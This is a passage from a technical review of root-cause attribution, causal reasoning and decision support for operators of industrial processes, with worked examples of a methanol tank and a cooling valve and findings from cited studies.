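Researchers can measure the combined effect of these problems by tampering with a known device and checking where it appears in the ranking. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, did this for 156 manipulations of sensors and of actuators such as valves and pumps. The manipulations came from two water systems and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used in many diagnosis studies. Earlier studies had reported good results, but on ten attacks or fewer.

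Fung and colleagues first ranked the devices by how far each reading was from a model's prediction when the alarm sounded. With three types of neural network, the top-ranked device was the right one in 24% to 39% of the detected cases, and the right device was missing from the top ten in 28% to 34%. SHAP did worse, placing the right device on average 19% to 22% of the way down the list, compared with 14% to 19% for the simple ranking.

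Timing explains part of the failure. In one attack on a chemical sensor, the network took more than 100 seconds to raise an alarm, and by then many other readings had changed as the plant reacted. When the alarm came almost at once, most of the model's input was still normal data from before the attack. SHAP and similar methods did better when their input began at the moment of the attack, but an operator does not know when that was. Averaging several methods worked best, particularly 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Manipulations of devices with only a few settings, such as on and off, remained the hardest to trace.

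Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners, mostly in control-system security, how useful an imperfect list would be. The practitioners rated a list of five devices 4.14 out of 5 if it missed the culprit one time in ten, but only 1.57 if it missed half the time. The neural networks' actual top-five lists missed it in 37% to 45% of cases. Seven people is a very small sample, but their answers suggest that a short list has to include the culprit most of the time to be worth showing.

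Newer methods still have this problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for 36 attacks on the Secure Water Treatment testbed, and in 14 of them the top three devices included none of those attacked. Grouping the inputs by device, as Franco de la Peña and colleagues did, improves the ranking but can still point to a neighbouring device. In an attack on one valve, their method assigned most of the attribution to another valve in the same stage of the process, which would at least send a technician to the right area.

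Some developers still judge explanations by single examples. In *ASTRO*, Yar, Lail and Shah (2026) show a SHAP plot that highlights the right level sensors in one attack, and take it as confirmation that their model located the attack correctly. Given the results of Fung and colleagues, one success is weak evidence that the plot for the next alarm will highlight the right sensors.

### Two faults behind one low flow

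Even if an attribution points to the right reading, the operator still has to find out what made that reading abnormal. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), on cyberattacks against nuclear reactors, notes that an unusual signal can come from false data, a broken sensor or a harmless change in operation.

The methanol tank has the same ambiguity. Mietkiewicz and colleagues simulate two faults that each cause low nitrogen flow. In one, the automatic control of the nitrogen valve fails, and in the other, the primary nitrogen supply system fails. At first, both faults produce the same readings and the same attribution, but they need different remedies.

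Their decision support system searches for the fault with a Bayesian network. This is a graph of the plant's variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Some of the variables are possible faults. The system looks for readings that contradict each other, using the measure

conf = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

Here e₁ to eₙ are the observations. The numerator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they occur together according to the model. The value is negative when the observations support each other, and a positive value signals a conflict.

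Suppose, for example, that the controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 2% of the time, mostly because operators have set it low by hand. The two occur together only 0.2% of the time, because automatic mode normally keeps the flow near 4 cubic metres an hour. The measure is log(0.9 × 0.02 / 0.002) = log 9, or about 2.2, so there is a conflict.

The system then adds a possible fault to the observations and recalculates the measure. Suppose the control valve fails 0.1% of the time, and the valve failure, automatic mode and low flow occur together 0.09% of the time. The measure becomes log(0.9 × 0.02 × 0.001 / 0.0009) = log 0.02, or about −3.9. Adding the fault resolves the conflict, so the system reports the fault. The two observations raise the probability of a valve failure from 0.1% to 45%.

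A failed primary system would explain the low flow just as well, so the diagnostic system cannot yet distinguish the two faults. It first diagnoses a control valve fault and checks again after ten seconds. If only the automatic control has failed, the flow should respond when the operator sets it by hand. If the flow still does not match its set point, this new conflict leads the system to change its diagnosis to a failure of the primary system. Setting the flow by hand is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it. Interventions can distinguish faults that produce the same observations.

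The method can only find faults that its designers have included. A flow meter stuck at a low reading would also fail to respond to a new set point, so these two checks would wrongly indicate a supply failure. The operator could tell the difference from the tank pressure, which would not fall if nitrogen were still flowing in. To detect the stuck meter without the operator, the system would need a variable for the meter's state.

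### Causal graphs and plant knowledge

Other root-cause methods also add information that an attribution lacks, and differ mainly in where they get it.

| Method | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution or contribution plot | A model, usually trained on normal data | A ranking of sensors |
| Causal graph drawn by engineers | Knowledge of the process, kept up to date | The abnormal variables furthest upstream |
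| Causal graph learned from data | Long records, and assumptions about how effects spread | A list of candidate variables |
| Fault classifier | Labelled examples of every fault | The name of a known fault |
| Bayesian network with faults | A process model, a list of faults and their probabilities | The fault that best explains the readings |

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For the tank, arrows run from the nitrogen supply to the flow and from the flow to the pressure. If the flow and the pressure are both low and the supply is normal, the search for the fault starts at the flow, because nothing upstream of it looks wrong. Control loops complicate this search. The pressure also affects the controller, which moves the valve and changes the flow, so the arrows form a circle with no obvious start.

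Learning the arrows in a causal graph from data is difficult. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) applied several methods to the Tennessee Eastman process and compared the results with a graph based on engineering knowledge. Neither correlation nor transfer entropy, which measures how well one signal's past helps to predict another, recovered the known links. The paper's own learning method did much better. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) tested other methods on the same plant. Five came close to the true graph, two added many false links, and one missed many real ones. Researchers can make these comparisons because they already know the correct graph. An engineer who learns a graph for a new plant can check it only by going through the arrows with people who know the process.

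*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) used SHAP to choose the most influential of the plant's 52 variables, in some cases as few as ten, and then ran five algorithms that learn causal graphs from them. The graphs and the SHAP values both emphasised the cooling and separation systems. The paper treats this agreement as support for the result, but it is weak evidence because the algorithms received only variables that SHAP had already ranked highly. If SHAP gave the real cause a low rank, no graph could include it. The graphs also cannot contain cycles, so they cannot fully represent a control loop.

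*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) presents a method that handles causal cycles without requiring the causal graph in advance. It produces a short list containing the true root cause and any of its direct causes that lie on the same cycle. In the tank's pressure loop, a disturbance in the flow would therefore put both the flow and the valve on the list. The proof requires linear relationships, a strong disturbance, and effects that spread as they do in normal operation. A stuck valve can violate the last condition, because the flow no longer responds to the controller. Schkoda tested the method on simulations and on data from biology and cloud computing, so its performance in chemical plants is unknown.

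Results on the Tennessee Eastman process are encouraging but hard to compare. *Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* (2018) counted how many variables an engineer would have to check before reaching the true cause. Its graph-based method did best on six of eight faults. On one fault, every existing method ranked the true cause among the last few variables, so an engineer would have done better checking them in random order. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) cites a newer causal network that, compared with standard methods, raised the rate of correct detections by 23% and cut false ones by 61%. Those are relative changes, so an operator cannot tell from them how often the named cause is right.

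Developers have also begun to use large language models to combine sensor data, plant knowledge and the output of diagnostic tools. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether this improves the diagnosis. Seven language models each diagnosed 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, choosing from six classes. They received a summary of the readings and a reference text that described the variables, the parts of the plant and the possible faults. With only this information, they were right 64.7% of the time. Adding the diagnosis of a small statistical classifier raised their accuracy to 77.4%, but the classifier alone reached 83.3%.

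The language models did not correct their answers often enough. When a model was initially wrong and the classifier was right, the combined answer was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. When the model was initially right and the classifier was wrong, the model gave up its correct answer in 15 of 99 cases. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 92.8% accuracy, so the language models were right in some cases that the classifier got wrong. Kim deliberately selected a classifier that made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement, but the plant would still have had more correct diagnoses using the classifier alone.

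## Choosing an action from its consequences

Once the operator has a diagnosis, or a short list of possible faults, they must decide what to change. The input with the largest attribution may not be the right one, because it could be a symptom of the upset, a response to it, or something nobody can change. To choose well, the operator has to compare what each action would lead to.

### The cooling valve

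A controller opens a chemical reactor's cooling-water valve whenever the reactor runs hot. The table summarises 1,000 hours of invented records, which show the temperature and valve position at the start of each hour and whether the reactor shut down before the hour ended. In ten of the hot hours, the valve stayed nearly closed because someone had switched the controller off.

| Reactor | Valve | Hours | Shutdowns | Rate |
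|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Open | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Hot | Nearly closed | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Normal | Open | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Normal | Nearly closed | 890 | 0 | 0% |

The reactor shut down in 18 of the 100 hours with an open valve and in 6 of the 900 hours with a nearly closed one. A model whose only input is the valve position will therefore predict an 18% chance of a shutdown when the valve is open and 0.7% when it is nearly closed. A feature attribution assigns the whole difference to the valve position. If an operator moved the valve from open to nearly closed while the reactor was hot, the predicted chance would fall to 0.7%, but the real chance would rise from 20% to 60%.

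The model's output is a probability given an observation. The operator needs a probability under an intervention, which statisticians write with the word "do":

P(shutdown | valve) = Σ P(shutdown | valve, t) × P(t | valve)

P(shutdown | do(valve)) = Σ P(shutdown | valve, t) × P(t)

Here t is the temperature, hot or normal, and the two formulas differ only in the last term. An open valve is evidence of heat, since 90% of the hours with an open valve were hot. Forcing the valve open gives no information about the temperature at the start of the hour, so the second formula uses the overall share of hot hours, 10%. Forcing the valve open in every hour would give a shutdown rate of 0.1 × 20% = 2%, and forcing it nearly closed would give 0.1 × 60% = 6%. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) defines confounding as this gap between the outcome predicted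 from an observation and the effect of an intervention.

Giving the model the temperature as a second input solves the problem in this case. With a normal reactor and a nearly closed valve as the baseline, the Shapley formula gives 40 points to the temperature and −20 to the open valve, so the valve's attribution now has the right sign. But this works only because temperature is the only common cause and the records include some hot hours with the valve nearly closed. If the controller had never been off, the records would include no such hours.

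### Records of a plant under control

Real plants produce the same reversal. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Increasing the reflux, the condensed product returned to the top of the column, makes the product purer. But in the plant's records, high reflux went with low purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell.

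Suppose each extra tonne of reflux an hour raises purity by 0.1 points, and the controller adds 5 tonnes an hour for every point that purity falls below its set point. If outside disturbances cause all the variation, the records show purity one point lower whenever reflux is 5 tonnes an hour higher. A model fitted to these records will estimate that each extra tonne an hour lowers purity by 0.2 points, which has the opposite sign to the true effect. The estimate is the inverse of the controller's rule (one point per 5 tonnes an hour), and it would be the same if reflux had no effect on purity.

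Desai and colleagues give the general formula for linear systems. The fitted effect equals the true effect plus a term for the correlation between the input and the disturbances. In this example, the true effect is 0.1 and the correlation term is −0.3, so the fitted effect is −0.2. They correct for this by adding small random changes to the input that are unrelated to the disturbances. Dividing the effect of these changes on purity by their effect on reflux gives the true value of 0.1.

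Engineers do this with a step test, a series of changes that they agree on with the plant staff beforehand. They may not be allowed to switch the controller off. *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023) works within this restriction by changing the set points of a heating furnace, one of them between 360 and 366 °C, while its controller stays on. Siang and colleagues also advise checking the plant's records of whether each control loop was in automatic or manual mode before fitting a model.

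Controllers can also hide a cause, as when extra nitrogen masks a leak in the methanol tank. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) reproduces this with a simulated controller. The more strongly it controls a real cause, such as a vessel's temperature, the harder that cause's effect is to detect. The benchmark also varies the purity of the raw material between batches, which changes several measurements at once, including some that have no effect on the outcome. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) suggests that if a disturbance ought to move a quantity and does not, something is probably controlling that quantity.

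### What an operator can change, and how fast

Knowing the true effect of a variable is not enough if nobody can set it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, which is about helping people to reverse a model's decision, distinguish three kinds of variable:

- **Fixed.** Nothing the operator does affects it. Outdoor temperature is an example, and so is the quality of feed that has already arrived.
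- **Changeable only through something else.** Tank pressure has no lever of its own, but it responds to nitrogen flow and pump power.
- **Directly adjustable.** Set points, valves in manual mode and pump power belong here.

Ship fuel use depends on factors from all three groups. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (Marijan, Mohammed and Zaman, 2026) lists wind, waves, currents, speed and trim (how level the ship sits in the water) among the main influences. A navigator cannot control the waves but can slow down or take another route, so the waves the ship meets belong to the middle group. A large attribution to wave height may therefore be a reason to change course.

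A variable can also move between groups when a controller is switched on or off. Desai and colleagues give the example of a room with a thermostat. For a given set point, the valve settles at whatever opening the room's heat balance requires, so a person can choose the temperature or the opening but not both. Switching the valve to manual removes the controller's rule. This can stabilize or destabilize a process, so engineers have to check the effect separately.

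Time limits the choice further. Siang and colleagues note that a change takes time to work through a process, and that the delay itself varies with the feed rate. For the methanol tank, the gas law that Mietkiewicz and colleagues use in their model shows how much time there is:

P = 1000 × 8.314 × 298 × M / (28 × V)

P is the pressure in pascals, M the mass of nitrogen in kilograms, V the volume of the gas space in cubic metres, 298 the temperature in kelvin and 28 the molar mass of nitrogen. If no nitrogen enters, M stays the same and the pressure is inversely proportional to V. The pressure starts at 101,900 pascals, the middle of the safe range, and reaches the bottom, 101,200, when the gas space has grown by just 0.7%.

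If the pump draws 4 cubic metres of methanol an hour and the gas space is 100 cubic metres, this takes about ten minutes. In a nearly full tank with a gas space of 20 cubic metres, it takes two minutes. Switching to the backup nitrogen supply also takes two minutes, so in the nearly full tank, switching alone would barely be fast enough. Halving the pump power would roughly double the time available, but it would also reduce the flow of methanol to the reactor.

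### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers have tried to make explanations more useful for choosing an action. One approach, the counterfactual explanation, states which changes to the inputs would have changed the model's output. An example is "if nitrogen flow had been 3.9 cubic metres an hour, the model would not have predicted an alarm". The software searches for the input x that is closest to the current one and gives a different output:

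minimise distance(x, x_now), subject to f(x) ≠ f(x_now)

A counterfactual has an advantage over an attribution because it names a target value at which the software has run the model. The counterfactual is therefore true of the model, though it may not be true of the plant. For the cooling-valve model, the nearest counterfactual is a nearly closed valve.

Even with a good model, knowing the target may not be enough to choose an action. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that grants a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for the loan. In other cases, side effects cancel the intended change. Karimi and colleagues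 prove that, in general, changing only the variables named in a counterfactual produces the state it describes only if those variables affect no other inputs.

They propose searching over interventions instead. The calculation infers the unseen background conditions from the current readings, applies an action in a causal model, and recalculates everything downstream. They tested it on 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks. Actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. They measured effort within a causal model they had fitted themselves, so the figures depend on that model being right.

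The method needs the causal graph and its equations, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes. Karimi and colleagues also left feedback loops to future work, and most plants have many of them. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that no method can guarantee a successful action without the true equations. The paper instead proposes ways to find actions with a high probability of success.

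*Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) avoids some of these assumptions by experimenting on a compressor system. Its method searches for the smallest change to a pressure controller's settings that makes the control loop meet its specifications. It tests settings close to the current ones to avoid a dangerous instability called surge. Because each trial is an intervention, the result does not depend on correlations in old records. Engineers can tune a controller this way, but an operator in an upset usually has no time for trials.

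*Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) points out that several counterfactuals can be valid at once and that some may be impossible to carry out. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people to compare explanations of rule-based smart environments. Participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to resolve a problem, and simple causal explanations when they were short of time. The sample was small, and an operator in an upset often has both a problem to resolve and little time.

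Counterfactual methods often include a "cost" that measures the effort of making a change but not the loss if the change fails or goes too far. If two changes would both prevent a predicted low-pressure alarm, these methods rank them by size, even if one could burst the tank.

### Causal Shapley values

The other approach keeps the Shapley formula but changes how it fills in missing inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines v(S) as the average of f(X) given do(X_S = x_S). An intervention sets the inputs in S to their current values, and the other inputs respond as they would in the real world. Ordinary interventional SHAP, despite its name, only changes the numbers that go into the model and lets nothing else respond.

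Suppose a model of the methanol tank uses only the pressure and adds 5 points of risk for every 100 pascals below normal. The pressure is 1,000 pascals below normal, so the model adds 50 points. Nitrogen flow is also low, and a flow this low would reduce the pressure by 800 pascals on average.

| Order | Flow adds | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flow first, then pressure | 40 | 10 |
| Pressure first, then flow | 0 | 50 |
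| **Average (causal Shapley values)** | **20** | **30** |
| **Ordinary interventional SHAP** | **0** | **50** |

The causal values assign credit to the flow, although the model never uses it, because the flow affects the pressure. A variant that allows only orders with causes before effects would assign 40 to the flow and 10 to the pressure. This draws the operator's attention further upstream, to something the operator can adjust. If both readings were low because of a shared cause, setting the flow would not change the pressure, and the causal values would return to 0 for the flow and 50 for the pressure.

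Heskes and colleagues demonstrated the difference with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted similar numbers of rentals for a day in October and a day in December, both at about 13 °C. Ordinary values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

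To use the method, someone has to put the inputs in at least a rough causal order and say whether the remaining correlations come from a shared cause or from mutual influence. Heskes and colleagues also assumed that the inputs were normally distributed. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) applied the method to a robot's controller and specified the causal order by hand. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal graph from data, which removes this manual step but relies on the kind of records that feedback distorts. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), most causal Shapley methods also miss interactions along individual links in the graph because they intervene on whole variables.

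Causal Shapley values do not correct the cooling-valve model's wrong prediction, because they describe how an intervention changes what the model predicts. The model's only input is the valve position, so setting the valve to open still gives a prediction of 18%, and the valve still gets all the points. The formula also has no term for the consequences of acting. The 20 points for nitrogen flow are a share of a risk score and do not account for the price of restoring the flow, the chance that this will work or the damage if it does not.

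### Calculating the expected cost

An influence diagram includes these missing elements. It is a Bayesian network, the kind of probability graph that Mietkiewicz and colleagues use to find faults, with two additions. Decision nodes represent the actions available, and utility nodes give a value to each outcome. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, write the expected utility of an action a as

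EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

The sum runs over the possible states h, such as different faults. P(h | e) is the probability of each state given the evidence e, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a in that state. The best action has the highest expected utility or, with costs instead of values, the lowest expected cost.

In an invented example for the methanol tank, the nitrogen flow is low because of a fault in either the control valve (probability 0.7) or the primary nitrogen system (probability 0.3). Setting the flow by hand works with little penalty if the valve's automatic control has failed, but wastes time if the primary system has. Switching to the backup supply works in both cases, with a moderate penalty.

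| Action | Cost if valve fault (0.7) | Cost if primary-system fault (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the flow by hand | 1 | 20 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = **6.7** |
| Switch to backup | 5 | 5 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = **5** |

Switching is the better choice, although the valve fault is more than twice as likely. A system that reported only the most likely fault and its usual remedy would recommend setting the flow by hand.

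If p is the probability of a primary-system fault, setting the flow by hand has an expected cost of 1 + 19p. This equals the expected cost of switching, 5, when p is 4/19, or about 0.21, so the operator should set the flow by hand when p is below that. With the original probabilities, switching remains better as long as a failed manual attempt costs more than about 14.3, so the designers only need to know whether that cost is above or below this figure.

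The value of a better diagnosis follows from the same numbers. An operator who knew the fault for certain would set the flow by hand in the first case and switch in the second, at an average cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. That is 2.8 less than switching immediately, so a check that identified the fault for certain would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than 2.8.

The formula uses P(h | e) because the fault has already happened and the operator's choice cannot change it. The choice does change what happens next, so the costs must come from a model of interventions. If the designers took the costs or probabilities from records of what followed when the valve was open, the diagram could recommend closing the cooling valve as confidently as the faulty model did. An action with a low average cost can also lead to an outcome that a company would never accept. The designers can exclude such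 actions first and compare only the rest, much as the framework of Misra and colleagues rejects an unsafe action regardless of its other merits.

### The published advice for the tank

Mietkiewicz and colleagues built their influence diagram mostly from physical equations such as the gas law. An arrow runs from each decision, such as the set point for nitrogen flow, to the quantities it affects. Further arrows lead to the pressure, to outcomes such as an explosion, and finally to a monetary cost, which is about $1 million for a tank explosion. Because the arrows from the decisions represent physical effects, the diagram forecasts the effects of interventions.

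The diagram repeats this structure ten times, once for each of the next ten minutes, and each copy's predicted pressure is the starting point for the next. The software compares sequences of actions over the full ten minutes. These forecasts assume that the operator makes the right decision at each later step, so they may be too optimistic for someone who hesitates.

The diagram divides each quantity into ranges to keep its probability tables small, so it can recommend only a range. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning to keep the process close to its set point, then picks an exact value. The system uses this value only if it lies within that range, and otherwise keeps the diagram's recommendation.

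The simulated plant had three faults to deal with:

- **Control valve fault.** The system advises the operator to turn off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, which the second model refines to 5.6. This is more than the normal flow of about 4, because the pressure has already fallen and has to recover.
- **Primary-system fault.** The advice is to switch to the backup supply. The changeover takes two minutes, during which the nitrogen flow is between 0 and 1.5 cubic metres an hour, so the operator also reduces the pump power to slow the fall in pressure. Once the pressure is back in its target range, the pump returns to automatic control.
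- **Fault in the heat recovery section.** The operator first tries to adjust the cooling water by hand. When that fails, the advice is "call supervisor", because someone has to repair the fault on site. Meanwhile the operator watches the reactor temperature, and the system suggests a new cooling-water temperature if it strays.

None of these instructions would follow from an attribution to nitrogen flow or cooling water. The pump, for example, is working normally and did not cause the upset, but slowing it is the quickest way to gain time. Calling the supervisor changes no variable in the process model.

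The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the probabilities not based on physical equations still need careful revision. They tested the system with participants in a simulated control room, but such a trial cannot establish whether the fault probabilities and costs are right for a real plant.

### Written procedures and model predictive control

Most plants already have other sources of advice, such as written procedures. Experts chose the actions in these procedures in advance, when they had time to think about hazards and consult colleagues. Operators need no forecast to follow a procedure during an upset, and their authority to do so is clear. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that procedures can be outdated, too long or badly laid out, and they link such shortcomings to major accidents, including the Piper Alpha explosion. Abbas and colleagues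 add that guidance from fixed rules ignores uncertainty. A procedure for a valve fault does little to help an operator who is only 70% sure the valve is at fault, unless its writers planned for that uncertainty.

Model predictive control calculates actions continuously. A model forecasts how the process will respond to different sequences of moves over the next minutes or hours. The controller searches for the sequence with the lowest total of

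q × (forecast − set point)² + r × (control action)²

summed over the forecast period, where q and r are weights that engineers choose. It carries out the first move, takes new readings and repeats the calculation. Limits on valves and temperatures go into the search as constraints, and delays and side effects are part of the model. The result could also go to an operator as a recommendation, which raises the question of how to explain an optimiser's output.

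This makes predictive control well suited to finding the best settings while the equipment works. But its usual cost function measures distance from a set point, not the damage from an accident. The standard calculation also assumes one model of the plant, so if a valve has stuck, the forecast will be wrong until a person or another system reports the fault to the controller. An influence diagram can weigh several possible faults at once.

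| Source of advice | How it chooses an action | To build it | To maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | Experts decide in advance | Expert time and a safety review | Rewrite it when equipment or practice changes |
| Model predictive control | Best forecast within the limits | A model of how the process responds, from step tests or physics | Refit the model as the plant drifts |
| Influence diagram | Lowest expected cost across possible faults | Physical equations, fault probabilities and costs | Update all three |

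Building any of these models for a whole plant takes a lot of work. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a full model infeasible within their project and covered only the parts that their three scenarios required. They describe working with physical equations as difficult and slow, and warn that a simpler model of the whole process might give only generic advice. Marijan and colleagues describe a similar choice in shipping between physics-based models, which need little historical data but require details of the ship's components that may not be public, and data-driven models, which need many records.

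Maintenance may matter even more. Siang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey of Japanese plants about soft sensors, which are models that estimate qualities too slow or expensive to measure continuously. Over 90% of the models were linear, and the most pressing problem was keeping them accurate as feed, equipment and instruments changed. Siang and colleagues conclude that plant staff would usually prefer a slightly less accurate model that lasts longer. The same reasoning favours a small influence diagram for a few serious upsets over a large one that nobody has time to revise.

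The three sources can also work together. Procedures can supply the list of permitted actions, an influence diagram can choose among them, and a predictive controller can calculate the exact setting. Mietkiewicz and colleagues likewise intend their system to supplement the plant's procedures. But all three must reflect the same plant. If engineers install a faster backup supply that cuts the cost of switching from 5 to 2, switching becomes the better choice whenever the probability of a primary-system fault exceeds about 5% instead of 21%. At a probability of 10%, a diagram with the old figure would still recommend setting the flow by hand.

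## Presenting advice and reasons to the operator

Once software has calculated which action is best, its designers still have to decide what the operator sees: what comes first, in which units, with which alternatives, with how much uncertainty, and when. Suppose nitrogen has stopped flowing into a nearly full methanol tank. An attribution might read "nitrogen flow 50, pump power 20, liquid level 10". A message written for the operator might look like this:

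> **Switch to the backup nitrogen supply and halve the pump power now.**
> Tank pressure will leave its safe range in about 2 minutes, or 4 at half pump power.
> The cause is probably a control valve fault (70%), but it could be a primary supply fault (30%).
> If you know that the primary supply is working, set the flow by hand instead.

### Action, diagnosis or evidence first

This message opens with the action, as the three experts who commented on *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* wanted. Two were process engineers, and the third was a specialist in the ore-grinding machine that the explanations concerned. Their feedback was informal, and nobody measured whether putting the action first led to better decisions.

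Other designers follow the order in which operators work through an upset. A prototype from Idaho National Laboratory for nuclear operators goes through detection, validation, diagnosis and finally recommendation. Some decision support for pilots also does not start with a recommendation. An operator who sees the evidence first can form a view before reading the advice, which matters most when the advice is wrong.

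*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* measured that risk in an experiment with 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display that described the icing, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had neither. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display. The loss was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. The status display gave no command, so the experiment does not show whether placing evidence above an instruction gives the same protection.

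A two-minute deadline is still a good reason to show the recommended action first. One compromise is to show the action first only for faults on which the designers have tested the advice, and the readings first for all others.

A display can hide detailed reasons until the operator wants them. Pollard (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing*, describes a display that shows drivers in a coal mine a recommended route and keeps the SHAP values behind an information icon. Six people tried an early version and then a later one, and their average number of errors fell from 0.67 to 0.17. But the later version also had sound cues and better handling of blocked tunnels, and the same people had already practised on the first, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of SHAP.

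### Units, alternatives and uncertainty

The grinding experts preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and a percentage of maximum speed to the raw figure. Rounding removes precision that an operator can't use, though a value near a limit should round towards the safe side. Converting the units can help even more. An operator may not remember that a tank pressure 700 pascals below normal is at the edge of the safe range, but a time such as "2 minutes" shows how urgent the problem is.

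Listing every possible action would slow the operator down, but the second-best one is often worth including. In the methanol example, switching to the backup supply costs less on average than setting the flow by hand, unless the chance of a primary-supply fault is below about 21%. The last line of the message lets the operator use information the software lacks, such as a colleague's recent report that the primary supply is fine.

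The same threshold can help designers decide how much uncertainty to show. The choice is the same whether the chance of a supply fault is 30% or 35%, but a fall to 15% would reverse it. The display could therefore show the estimate alongside the probability at which the advice changes. The estimate also has to apply to the present case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* points out that operators often know only a system's overall reliability, which is not enough to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case. A system that is right 90% of the time overall may be right almost always on common faults but only half the time on rare ones.

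### During an alarm flood

In September 2022, a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had a fatal fire after more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded to critical ones late or wrongly. According to a summary of the investigation by AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, people can respond to no more than 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the refinery's operators had as many as 281 in that time.

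Attaching an explanation to every alarm would make this worse. An operator reading 240 words a minute would need about 35 minutes to read 281 explanations of 30 words each. Designers can instead show one message for each fault, keep it in a fixed place and update it as the diagnosis changes. At first, the message needs only the action to take and the deadline.

It also helps to give advice before the operator's workload peaks. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of an assistant that forecasts controllers' workload so that it can increase its help before a peak. At the lowest level, the assistant only provides information. At the next, it recommends a step and waits for confirmation, and at the highest, it starts a task and notifies the controller, who can veto it.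 The assistant handles only non-critical tasks and keeps its reasons brief. The paper also describes workshops with controllers, but does not measure the assistant's effect on their work.

### Explaining an optimiser's settings

When the advice comes from an optimiser, the operator may want to know why today's setting differs from yesterday's. The grinding study answers this question for high-pressure grinding rolls, two rollers that crush ore between them. The operator sets the pressure and the roll speed. The optimiser uses a physics-based model to find the settings that minimise

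L = w₁ (predicted throughput − target)² + w₂ (predicted product size − target)²

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The measure of product size is the size that 80% of the particles fall below.

To explain the result, the developers need to know how the best settings respond to each input. They could change the inputs and rerun the optimiser many times, as KernelSHAP does. Implicit differentiation is faster. At the best settings p*, the slope of L with respect to the settings is zero. When an input s changes slightly, p* has to move by just enough to keep that slope at zero, which gives

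∂p*/∂s = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂p∂s

H, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the settings, describes how sharply L curves around its minimum. The last factor measures how much the slope of L changes with the input.

In a simplified, invented case, the only setting is the pressure p, in bar, and the product size is 2,075 − 5p micrometres. The optimiser minimises L = (2,075 − 5p − t)², where t is the target size. H is then 50 and the last factor is 10, so the best pressure falls by 10/50 = 0.2 bar for each extra micrometre in the target. Raising the target from 1,450 to 1,460 lowers the best pressure from 125 to 123 bar. This case is simple enough to solve directly, but the formula also works when the model is too complicated to solve on paper.

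GradientSHAP then adds up these slopes along a straight line from the baseline inputs s⁰ to the current inputs s:

φᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂p*/∂sᵢ dα, with the slope taken at s⁰ + α(s − s⁰)

With a single baseline, this is the same calculation as Integrated Gradients. It took about 8 seconds, while KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples took 363. Across 72 pairs of operating points, the two methods' attributions had a correlation above 0.99 for all but one of the scalar inputs.
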